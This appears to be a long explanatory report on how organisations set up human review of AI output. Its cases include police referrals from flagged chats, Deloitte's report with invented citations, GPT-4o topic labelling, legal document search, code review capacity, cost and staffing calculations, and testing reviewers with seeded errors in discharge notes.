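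| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers referred | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Other users referred | 0.5%, or about 500 | 5%, or about 5,000 |
| Share of referrals that concern an attacker | About 1 in 50 | About 1 in 300 |

In this example, reporting each additional attacker means making about 750 more false reports. Whether that is worth it depends on what the police do with a report. If an officer checks the name against earlier visits and gun records and finds nothing, the harm is small, although the police now hold that person's private conversation. If armed officers go to 750 homes, some of those visits could end badly, and the police will have less time for urgent calls.

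People may also stop asking for help. Laura Huey, a sociologist, told Global News that people use these apps for psychological counselling. Someone frightened by her own violent thoughts might tell a chatbot before she tells a doctor, but fear of the police could stop her from telling the chatbot. Some users were angry about the policy in 2025, but their anger doesn't show how many have changed what they write.

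OpenAI made over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). Nobody can tell whether that is too many or too few without knowing how many cases reviewers considered and what the police found. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that the company will publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, which would be a good place to include this information.

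Some measures alert people other than the police. OpenAI now notifies parents when a linked teenager's account breaks its rules on violent threats. The Tumbler Ridge shooter was 17 when OpenAI banned her, but the company didn't introduce parental controls until that autumn, and they work only if the family has linked the accounts. For adults at risk of self-harm, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that lets users choose someone for the company to notify. This would be less suitable for threats to others, since the chosen person might be the target or an accomplice.

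### What threat-assessment experts add

A reviewer trained only on OpenAI's usage policies can tell that a violent story breaks a rule. A threat-assessment specialist looks for signs that the writer is moving towards an attack, such as acquiring weapons, studying a place or choosing a date. An angry user who threatens her boss may do nothing, while someone with a real plan may never write a threat. Mental health professionals can also recognise unwanted violent thoughts, which some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have and dread acting on.

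This expertise probably helps both to identify people who are quietly planning violence and to clear people who only sound dangerous. It works less well from a transcript. A clinician can ask a patient whether she has a gun, and a school's threat-assessment team can talk to a student's teachers. OpenAI's experts have the chats and whatever else the company knows about the account. They could ask the police about earlier incidents, but they would have to identify the user, which is most of what a referral does.

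OpenAI has not published evidence of how much its experts improve decisions. It could give old cases to two groups of reviewers, one with expert help and one without, and compare their referrals with what the police later found. Attacks are too rare for this comparison to measure how many attackers each group would miss, but it could show whether experts reduce false reports.

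## Analytics: checking reports, classifications and document searches

Analytics turns data or documents into findings for managers, officials or lawyers, and its typical errors depend on the job. A consultant's report may cite a source that doesn't exist. If the source is a book, a reviewer can usually check this within minutes, whereas a reviewer who decides not to report a ChatGPT user may never learn whether she was right. Software that sorts thousands of items by topic may put many in the wrong category while the totals still look reasonable. A document search may leave out a file without anyone noticing.

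### False references in a government report

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which uses software to help penalise welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cost about A$440,000.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors in the report and alerted the media. According to The Independent's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, he noticed the first because the report credited a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford, with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. A journalist then put a list of errors to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The table draws on emails the department later released.

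| What Deloitte's report contained | What a check finds |
|---|---|
| A book by Crawford about Centrelink, the welfare agency | She never wrote it |
| An article by Terry Carney in a 2024 law journal | His article in that issue has a different title |
| A quotation from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a judge's orders in the Amato case, about a welfare debt | The orders have no such paragraphs, and the quotation appears nowhere in them |
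| A case number for Amato | The number belongs to an unrelated migration case |

Rudge considered the invented quotation more serious than the invented books, because it misstated the law to a government that had asked whether its system was lawful.

### The reviews that missed them

Deloitte explained the cause in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance has released. The employment department had approved an AI tool for analysing computer code. Shortly before delivery, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own chatbot, to shorten a summary of the Amato case and to complete and format the citations. Everyone on the team had been trained to check AI output against its sources. Deloitte wrote that its staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

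In October, Deloitte's chief executive gave a harsher account, accepting in a letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both statements can be true if somebody reviewed the output less thoroughly than the firm's rules required. Neither identifies the reviewer or the time available for the review.

The employment department had checked the footnotes too. On 1 July an official sent Deloitte twelve corrections, nine about broken links and three about page numbers. She had evidently clicked on the links, but the invented books and articles had none. The timetable gave the department until the end of the next day to comment and Deloitte one more day to make changes.

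Deloitte was also slow to investigate properly once it knew of the problem. On the day the journalist's questions arrived, it drafted a reply claiming that the content of each cited article was accurate and that only "a few titles" did not match, although two of the works in question were books that did not exist.

### What the department required

On 8 September Tania Rishniw, deputy secretary of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, made three demands of Deloitte in a letter that the department has also released. Deloitte had to deliver corrected documents, with a statement for publication on how it had verified the citations. It had to correct its letter to the Department of Finance, in which Deloitte suggested it had told the employment department about AI's part in the errors. It also had to repay the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11.

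Deloitte withdrew the claim on 12 September, as HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* reports. It also repaid the instalment, which was less than a quarter of the fee, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, a press release from the Australian Greens, who wanted a tougher response.

Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a fresh review, and the firm sent a new version on 26 September, maintaining that the findings and recommendations had not changed. Its covering letter mentions a new passage about the approved code tool but none about the chatbots it had blamed for the false citations. On 3 February 2026, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced this version too. Its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) gives the reason only as "identified corrections", so the fresh review had apparently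 missed something.

The Department of Finance began to review Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). The law firm Mallesons describes model contract clauses that Australian agencies can use to require a supplier to get written approval before it uses an AI system. An agency would then at least know which parts of a report to check hardest.

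### Open each source, match each quotation, rerun each figure

Three simple checks would have caught nearly all of this.

The reviewer should open each source. The department's released papers include a table in which somebody did this for the report's 141 footnotes, marking each citation "Accurate" or "Review required". Besides the invented works, the checker found two authors with their first names swapped and an ombudsman's report with the wrong number. At ten minutes a footnote, the job would take about three working days. That is a short time for a report that cost A$440,000, but more than the July timetable allowed.

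Anyone who can use a library catalogue can check that a book exists, but judging whether a source supports the sentence that cites it takes more knowledge. The journalist objected that Deloitte had cited Carney's real article to support the kind of system the article argued against, and Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic". A reviewer would need to read the article and understand welfare policy to settle the disagreement.

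Replacement sources need the same scrutiny as the original citations. In the checking table, the alternative to a non-existent article by Carolyn Adams on choice and responsibility in social security is her real article on the structure of the information commissioner's office. A real source added afterwards to fill a footnote is little better than an invented one unless it supports the claim.

The reviewer should also find each quotation in the original, at the place cited. This check would have shown within a minute that the citation for the Amato quotation was wrong, because the original has no paragraph 25.

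Finally, she should recalculate each figure. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks Deloitte compensation over report errors*, which summarises an investigation by The Guardian, describes wrong totals in a later Deloitte report on merging universities in Western Australia. In one scenario, the report gave the sum of $514 million and $145 million in costs as $399 million instead of $659 million. In another, it gave the sum of $396 million and $116 million as $823 million instead of $512 million. Deloitte had disclosed that it used AI for research, summaries and proofreading. This does not prove that AI caused the wrong totals, but a reviewer can find such errors by redoing the addition, without knowing their cause.

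The state government was told that the errors did not affect the modelling. It still suspended Deloitte from most state contracts for three months and demanded its $166,000 back, according to Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*. Fortune (2025) had already reported on fabricated research in another Deloitte report, written for a Canadian government.

### Sorting parliamentary questions by topic

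Nobody can check millions of items by hand, so organisations often let software choose which ones a person sees. *Beyond accuracy* tested one such selection rule on 1,200 questions that British MPs put to the prime minister between 1997 and 2008. The AI model GPT-4o assigned each question to one of 21 policy topics, and the study compared its labels with those of human coders. It ran the model in eight setups, which differed in details such as whether the instructions included examples or asked for reasoning.

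The rule scored each label by the highest probability the model gave to any valid topic code at a chosen point in its answer. Labels scoring below 0.99 would go to a reviewer. The table compares the default setup with one in which the model reasoned step by step. The numbers of questions are calculated from the study's percentages.

| | Default setup | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that match the human coding | 69.6% | 68.5% |
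| Labels sent to a reviewer | 36.0%, or 432 | 0.9%, or about 11 |
| Labels that differ from the human coding and reach no reviewer | About 126 | About 372 |

The rule was useful in the default setup, where more than half of the labels it flagged differed from the human coding, compared with about one in six of the rest. With step-by-step reasoning it was almost useless, because nearly every label scored close to 1, including those that differed from the human coding. One cause may be that the study took the score from a point before the model had settled on its answer. An organisation that copied the rule without examining the score could make the same mistake.

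The study tested no reviewers, so it can't show how many of the flagged labels a person would have corrected.

Another possible rule is to send a question to a person whenever the setups disagree. That would have flagged 291 questions but missed another 191 on which all eight setups agreed with each other but not with the human coders.

The coders are not always right either. In 2006 an MP asked for help for women facing violence from their partners and described a refuge that was running out of money. The coders chose "Law and Crime", as did five setups, while three chose "Social Welfare". A reviewer needs instructions on how to classify a question that concerns both, or her decision will only be another opinion.

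How much these differences matter depends on the conclusion being drawn. The same five topics were the most common in every setup, so a report that only named them would be safe. A claim about which topic came first would depend on the setup, because three of them reversed the order of the top two, government operations and international affairs. The errors also did not cancel out. The eight setups gave 480 labels to 60 questions on public lands, of which 440 differed from the human coding, and most of those went to the same two larger topics.

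Auditing a sample of the unflagged labels would quickly expose a failed rule. In the step-by-step setup, a random sample of 100 would contain about 31 that differed from the coders' labels. For a small collection, checking everything may be simpler. The study's author also used AI to help code 37 policy documents, then compared every entry with the source herself.

### Searching a million documents for a lawsuit

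Relevant documents in a lawsuit, like cancers among low-risk mammograms, can be so rare that a small sample reveals little about them. In the United States and England, a party to a lawsuit may have to hand over relevant documents even if they damage its case. A large company can have millions of emails to search. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, software learns from those labels and ranks the rest, and the lawyers read the highest-ranked ones. They may discard the others unread.

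The usual measure of such a search is recall:

recall = relevant documents found / all relevant documents

If a collection contains 40,000 relevant documents and the search finds 30,000, recall is 75%. In practice nobody knows the total, so the lawyers audit a sample of the discarded files in what they call an elusion test.

Suppose the company has discarded a million files, and a lawyer reads 300 of them at random and finds nothing relevant. If 1% of the discarded files were relevant, the chance of drawing 300 irrelevant ones would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The sample therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 1%, so the million files could still include about 10,000 relevant ones.

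Dividing three by the sample size is a quick way to get this bound. The recall it implies depends on how many relevant documents the search has already found.

| Files sampled, none relevant | Relevant files that may remain in a million | Lowest recall if the search found 30,000 | Lowest recall if it found 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10,000 | 75% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 91% | 40% |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 97% | 67% |

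So the same clean sample of 300 files is fairly reassuring when a case has many relevant documents but nearly useless when it has few. These are worst cases, and the true number of missed files may be far lower. At a minute per file, checking 300 takes five hours and checking 3,000 takes 50 hours.

The calculation also assumes that the lawyer recognises every relevant document she reads. If she notices only 70% of them, the upper bound rises from 10,000 to about 14,000. Recall counts every relevant document equally, although one email in which a manager admits the fraud may matter more than a thousand calendar invitations.

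A sample is a better check on a document search than the lawyers' own impressions. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985), David Blair and M. E. Maron studied a keyword search of about 40,000 documents. The lawyers believed they had found 75% of the relevant ones, but they had found about 20%. Manual review also misses relevant documents. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack (2011) compared it with technology-assisted review in an official research exercise and found average recall of about 59% for manual review and 77% for technology-assisted review. Cormack had led one of the two technology teams, and both teams were unusually skilled, so the result is better evidence of what the method can do than of what an ordinary law firm will get from it.

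### How courts and parties agree on a standard

American courts set no general minimum for recall. The federal rules require a reasonable search proportionate to the needs of the case, and the parties are expected to discuss their methods early. They often write a protocol covering the software, the sampling and what happens if the results are poor. The judge approves it or settles what they can't agree on.

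In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a federal court in New York approved technology-assisted review for the first time. Four years later, in *Hyles v. New York City*, the same judge thought it the better method but refused to force a party to use it. He reasoned that the party producing the documents is normally best placed to choose the method. Under the rules of England's business courts, parties should consider the technology together and explain any decision not to use it, particularly when there are more than 50,000 documents to review.

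An order in a large American case about chicken prices, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), required a party that used technology-assisted review to draw a sample of 3,000 documents: 500 that its reviewers had marked relevant, 500 that they had marked irrelevant and 2,000 that the software had excluded. A lawyer who knew the subject then judged them all without seeing the earlier decisions. According to the order, recall of 70% to 80% was consistent with an adequate review but was not the only sign of one.

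This is one of the better designs for human review in any field. It measures the people as well as the software, and the lawyer does not see the decisions being checked, so she cannot copy them. Its main weakness is that she works for the party whose documents she is judging, so the other side has to trust her or ask the court to intervene.

Recall of 75% would be far too low for other checks in the same lawsuit. Before the company hands over documents, somebody has to remove confidential advice from its lawyers, and if a search caught only three-quarters of that advice, the opponent would receive the rest. American courts can order that such a mistake does not forfeit the advice's legal protection, but the opponent may already have read it.

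### The Aqua Book

The UK government has one guide, the *Aqua Book*, for nearly all its analysis, from a small spreadsheet to a national forecast. The Treasury first published it in 2015, after an expensive failure at the Department for Transport. In 2012 the department had cancelled a competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line because it found mistakes in its own calculations. Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, then reviewed how departments checked the models they relied on most.

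The latest edition of the guide sets four roles. A commissioner requests the analysis and explains its purpose, an analyst does the work, an assurer checks it, and an approver decides whether it is fit to use. The amount of checking should be proportionate to the risk, so a colleague's review may be enough for a minor estimate, while a model used to direct billions of pounds may need review by outside experts. Like Gaube and colleagues' template, the guide sets similar questions for every project and allows different answers.

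It also distinguishes verification, which is checking whether the analyst did the calculation correctly, from validation, which is checking whether it was the right calculation for the purpose. Checking the sum of the costs of a university merger is verification, while deciding whether "Law and Crime" is a sensible category for a question about a women's refuge is validation. A reviewer who is good at one can be very bad at the other.

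The Australian case shows a weakness in scaling checks to risk, although the *Aqua Book* does not apply there. Someone has to rate the risk first, and could rate it too low. Deloitte described its use of the chatbots as "publishing related tasks", and most people would rate formatting as low risk and check it quickly. But software that completes citations can invent them. The rating should therefore depend on what the tool can change rather than on what the task is called.

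Fixed thresholds also have problems. *Beyond accuracy* cites a separate UK framework for testing AI, whose example threshold requires reviewers to find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. If each of the 20 errors that Rudge found was in a different footnote, about 86% of Deloitte's footnotes were fine, and the report would have passed.

The evidence on whether departments follow the *Aqua Book* is mixed. The National Audit Office, which audits the government for Parliament, reported in *Financial modelling in government* (2022) that guidance had improved since the Macpherson review, but that practice varied between departments and many did too little to analyse how uncertain their results were. The report predates the widespread use of chatbots in offices, so it isn't evidence of how well departments check AI output.

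In October 2023 the Department for Education admitted that it had made a mistake with forecast pupil numbers when calculating the following year's school budgets in England. The budgets it had announced would have cost about £370 million more than it had available, so it had to reduce them. The calculation affected every state school in England, so a risk-based guide should have led to the most careful checking, but the mistake was still published. This one failure does not show how often departments check their work badly.

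## Comparing the cases and setting review requirements for a new job

The four review settings apply to all six kinds of work, but the choices differ greatly from job to job. The table shows the usual choices for each job, although practice varies within every row.

| Kind of work | Reviewer qualification | Evidence standard | Escalation route | Turnaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and test data | From online workers with a good record to physicians and mathematicians | The item itself, judged independently under written guidelines | A further reviewer, a majority or an average | The client's schedule, with pay largely setting the pace |
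| Breast screening | A breast radiologist; in the MASAI trial, nobody read alone without two years' experience | All the images, plus the AI's marks on high-scoring scans | Consensus meeting | No stated deadline |
| Insurance refusals | A licensed clinician, sometimes in the same specialty | The patient's history and circumstances, and her doctor's recommendation | Discussion with her doctor, appeal, independent review | 72 hours to seven days in many plans |
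| Online posts | Staff who know the rules and read the language | The post in context, or the validity of a legal order | Complaint to the platform, then an outside body | As little as one hour for some removals |
| Flagged chats | Trained reviewers, with behavioural experts for hard cases | The flagged chat, the conversation around it and the pattern over time | Deeper investigation, then possibly the police | No published deadline |
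| Analytics | Any careful person for sums and references, a subject expert for their meaning | The original source of each claim, quotation and figure | A second checker and an approver, or a judge | The delivery date or court timetable |

In every row, the reviewer needs the power to change the result, somewhere to send a case she cannot settle, and the material behind the output, such as the patient's file as well as the billing codes. Someone should also measure how many errors she catches, which few of the organisations in these cases appear to do.

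*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws a similar list from earlier work. An overseer is effective only if she has causal power (she can change the outcome), epistemic access (she can find out what she needs to know), self-control (she can act on her own judgement) and fitting intentions (she wants to prevent harm). Policies tend to neglect intentions. A labeller paid per item and a contractor who earns a share of refused claims both have a reason to want something other than preventing harm.

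The values differ most in turnaround and qualification, but jobs also differ in which mistake counts as worse. One radiologist's suspicion is enough to send a scan for discussion, while an insurer's software is often allowed to approve a request but not to refuse one. A rule such as "when in doubt, reject the output" would therefore protect the people affected by one job and hurt those affected by another.

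### Does adding a person improve the result?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To combine studies that used different scales, it expressed each result as *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

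The results differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. In decision tasks, where people choose among fixed options, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing text, it did better by 0.19, but there were only 34 such results and the gain could be due to chance. Most human review is closer to a decision task, because the reviewer accepts, changes or rejects something that already exists.

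The relative ability of people and the AI mattered even more. Together they did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One research team used the same setup for several tasks. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

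An AI that is better on average may still need a reviewer. Accuracy gives every error the same weight, so a reviewer who slightly lowers it may still be worth having if she stops the few errors that could kill someone.

Most of those experiments predate today's chatbots. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, points out that the review found no overall effect among its studies from 2022–23, which left some hope that people would combine better with newer systems. The same team's update, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, makes that less likely. It covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

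Only 171 of the update's 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents found and read the papers, and the team checked 30 at each stage, so some of the numbers may be wrong. When the team removed outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank to 0.20 but remained.

The update also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest investigating this further, since those experiments may have differed in other ways. An insurer could easily try it by having software match dates and codes, and asking the clinician only the question that needs medical judgement.

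*EduPanel* (2026) measured review more directly. Experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, after errors had been planted in some of the ratings. They objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. They often recognised a problem without changing their own rating, so a record of what reviewers noticed would overstate what they corrected.

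### When output grows faster than review

An organisation can start with sound review settings and lose them as the AI produces more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it joins the main code.

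The company reached its goal, but only in the tenth month. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

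If these percentages apply to the growth in volume, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, even though reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many as before.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes did not lead to noticeably more bug fixes in the following two weeks. Perhaps many of the earlier reviews were unnecessary. He et al. claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality, because their measures miss gradual damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. The company also gave developers unlimited AI budgets, so its output probably grew faster than that of most companies.

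Elsewhere, the evidence on how often people review AI-assisted code is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappears when the calculation weights contributors, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how reviewers treat its code.

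He and his colleagues advise companies to plan review capacity as carefully as they plan output, and to decide in advance which changes can skip human review. To do that, a company needs some idea of what a review is worth.

### When review is worth its cost

Review pays if the harm it prevents exceeds everything it costs:

*p* × *c* × *H* > *R* + (1 − *p*) × *w* × *W* + *D*

Here *p* is the probability that an output is wrong, *c* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *H* is the harm each correction avoids. On the other side, *R* is the cost of one review and *D* is the cost of the delay. The middle term covers the reviewer's own mistakes: *w* is the share of correct outputs she wrongly changes, and *W* is the harm each such change causes. This term is easy to forget. Gaube and colleagues consider oversight most demanding when it also reduces the risks people introduce.

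Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong, each error causes $5,000 of harm, delay costs nothing, and reviewers wrongly change 1% of correct outputs, which costs $200 each time. These figures are invented.

| Per item reviewed | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught | 50% | 10% |
| Harm avoided | $50.00 | $10.00 |
| Cost of the review | $40.00 | $20.00 |
| Cost of wrong changes | $1.96 | $1.96 |
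| Net result | Gain of $8.04 | Loss of $11.96 |

The generalist costs half as much and is still worse than having no reviewer. A manager who compared only hourly rates would choose her.

The specialist's gain could also easily become a loss. Her review stops being worth her fee once the error rate falls below about 1.7%, and at 1% it loses about $17 an item. If she wrongly changed 10% of correct outputs, the share the *EduPanel* experts objected to, her review would lose nearly $10 an item even at the original error rate.

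Better AI can make the sum worse in other ways. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so *c* falls as *p* falls. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as the AI becomes more accurate, which raises *R*.

Selective review can gain more than reviewing everything. Suppose software flags a tenth of the outputs and those contain 80% of the errors. The error rate among flagged outputs is then 16%, and the specialist gains about $358 on each one she reviews but loses about $31 on each unflagged output she reads. For every 1,000 outputs, reviewing only the flagged ones gains about $36,000, compared with $8,000 for reviewing them all. A sample of the unflagged outputs must still be audited, because the calculation no longer holds if the flags stop working.

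With selective review, the share of errors corrected depends on both the software and the reviewers, so an agency that pays only for better software improves only one of the two. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for food-aid payments in the United States. In one version, software flagged 60% of detectable errors and reviewers corrected 80% of the real errors it flagged. In another, software flagged 80% and reviewers corrected 60%. In both versions, reviewers corrected 48% of detectable errors, and 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target. When people also did ordinary review of unflagged cases, 25 jurisdictions reached it in the first version and 24 in the second.

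*H* is the hardest number to choose, and an organisation has a reason to set it low. If a wrongful refusal costs a patient $5,000 but costs her insurer only $500 in complaints and legal fees, the insurer itself will gain only $5 from a $40 review. The calculation should include harm to everyone affected. Where an error could cause a death, or violate a right that people hold however much it costs to respect, the calculation can be used to compare two ways of reviewing, but not to decide whether anyone should review at all.

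### How many reviewers the job needs

Suppose an organisation wants people to check 12,000 outputs a day and each check takes four minutes. That is 800 hours of checking a day. If a reviewer can do six hours of careful checking in a working day, with the rest going to breaks, training and meetings, the organisation needs 134 reviewers on duty. If a tenth of reviewers are away on any given day, it has to employ 149.

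A shorter deadline changes when people must work the 800 hours, but not the total. With a day and a half, all 134 people can work office hours and clear the night's cases in the morning. With one hour, somebody must be on duty all night, and if cases arrive evenly, about 34 people must be reviewing at any moment.

Items rarely arrive evenly. Suppose half of the day's 12,000 items arrive between six and ten in the evening. The organisation then needs 100 people reviewing at once during those hours and 20 for the rest of the day. If each person works one six-hour shift, that requires about 160 reviewers, and many of the evening team will be idle for part of their shift. With a looser deadline, the evening's surplus could wait until later, and the organisation wouldn't need the extra reviewers.

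A longer deadline cannot make up for a lasting shortage of reviewers. With 67 reviewers, half of each day's cases would go unreviewed, so the backlog would grow by about 6,000 a day whether the deadline was an hour or a month. The organisation would have to check fewer outputs, spend two minutes on each, or let the AI produce less. If it doesn't choose, the reviewers will probably decide for it by reading faster.

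Random variation in workload delays cases more in small specialist teams than in larger ones. If cases arrive at random and vary a lot in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait for a lone reviewer as the review time multiplied by *u* / (1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of her time that is busy. At four minutes a case, a specialist who is busy 80% of the time keeps cases waiting 16 minutes on average. If her manager fills more of her spare time, so that she is busy 95% of the time, the average wait rises to 76 minutes.

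An AI's accuracy also does not determine how many cases need a reviewer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. On 12,000 outputs, at four minutes per review, that difference would occupy about 13 reviewers.

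### The order of work, and a worked example

The review settings for a new job depend on each other, so it helps to choose them in this order:

1. List the errors the AI can make and the harm each would do.
2. Find out who can detect each error.
3. Fix what that person must examine.
4. Name who receives the cases she cannot settle.
5. Derive the turnaround from the time a proper review takes and the moment when harm begins.
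6. Test the arrangement with seeded errors.
7. Revise it.

Many organisations set the deadline and the budget first, and the reviewer gets whatever time is left. In an extreme example, Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on a claim.

Suppose the imaginary health company also runs an emergency department and wants AI to draft its discharge notes. A discharge note tells the patient and her family doctor what the staff found, did and prescribed.

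**Errors and harms.** *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one invention, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. The omissions were probably less serious than they sound, because physicians who wrote the same notes by hand left out the same item 58% of the time. The company's list should still separate a missing remark about a bruise from a missing allergy, and add wrong doses, which could do more harm than either.

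**Who can detect errors.** The treating physician knows whether anyone applied a splint. A clerk does not, though she can compare the medicines in the note with the prescription. In the same study, five of the six physicians who used the draft removed the invented treatment, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. One person is weak evidence that experience matters, but it would cost the company little to have a senior colleague countersign new physicians' notes until they pass a test.

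*For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, explains that omissions are hard to spot because the reader has to recognise that something is absent. Reading the draft carefully does not help much. The physician should work from a short list of items in the patient's record, such as allergies, changed medicines and pending test results, and check that each one appears in the draft.

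A better display may not make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a new interface helped people find errors in an AI agent's work faster and made them more confident, but hardly changed their final accuracy. The company should therefore judge its checklist by the errors physicians catch, not by whether they like it.

The evidence standard must also cover what happens after approval. GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back* warns that a good review is useless if the organisation then sends out a different version. The software should lock the note when the physician signs it and send only that version.

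**Escalation.** A junior physician takes a doubtful diagnosis to the senior physician on duty, and anyone takes a doubtful dose to the pharmacist. If the pharmacist goes home at eight, the specification has to name someone else for the night. A recurring fault needs a separate route, which should lead to someone who can switch the tool off.

**Turnaround.** Harm can begin when the patient leaves with a wrong note, so a physician has to review the note before then. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. At that rate, notes for 120 patients a day would take nine hours of physicians' time, and the tool saves time only if writing them by hand takes longer. With a 30-minute limit, one physician could clear six notes. If more than six patients are ready to leave at once, she needs help or a fallback, such as a short handwritten note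 with the essentials.

### Testing with seeded errors

Before the test, the company has reason to be hopeful. *For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But 7.8% is still high, and the research involved different software and reviewers.

A test of reviewers would show very little if it included no AI errors. In the mammography experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were right, the least experienced group rated 79.7% of the scans correctly and the most experienced 82.3%. When the suggestions were wrong, the figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%. The groups differed substantially only on the wrong suggestions, and even the most experienced group rated more than half of those scans incorrectly. As with training labels, a measure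 of agreement such as kappa would not replace a test that includes errors.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends a "forced error" mode in which a system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test its users. The provider would build the mode, and the deployer would use it before release and in training. The agency would allow it only in test environments, because a planted error in live work could become a real one.

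Airports do this during live work with threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns or bombs into X-ray images of real luggage and immediately notifies the security officer when she spots one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) notes that officers who fall below a monthly standard must take further training. It also cites research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not.

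Their own experiments suggest that seeding errors can improve attention as well as measure it, but mainly for errors that resemble the seeded ones. People searched screens of letters for a rare T or O. When one letter made up 80% of the seeded targets, its detection rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The other letter's rate rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. Letters on a screen are much simpler than medical notes, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, a hospital that seeds only wrong doses may train its physicians to look for those and little else.

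Seeded errors must also be convincing. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that some projected images look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. A reviewer who learns to recognise the fakes will score well without finding real errors.

Timing also matters. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent that sometimes made errors with no visible sign. Right after an obvious failure, they resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but they are a reason to scatter seeded errors among many correct outputs, since a test that presents one error after another would measure reviewers when they are most suspicious.

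AESIA's caution seems right for discharge notes, since a patient could go home with a wrong dose that the company had planted. The company can instead insert errors into some old notes and have physicians review the set in a copy of the real system, with the usual time limit. For training labels or a draft report, it could plant errors in live work and remove them before anyone used the result.

Suppose the company plants 20 errors of each type among several hundred unaltered notes, and the physicians catch 19 inventions, 17 wrong doses and 9 omissions. Reporting only the total, 45 out of 60, would hide that they missed 11 of the 20 omissions. The company should also count how often the physicians "corrected" an unaltered note, because that is *w* in the formula above.

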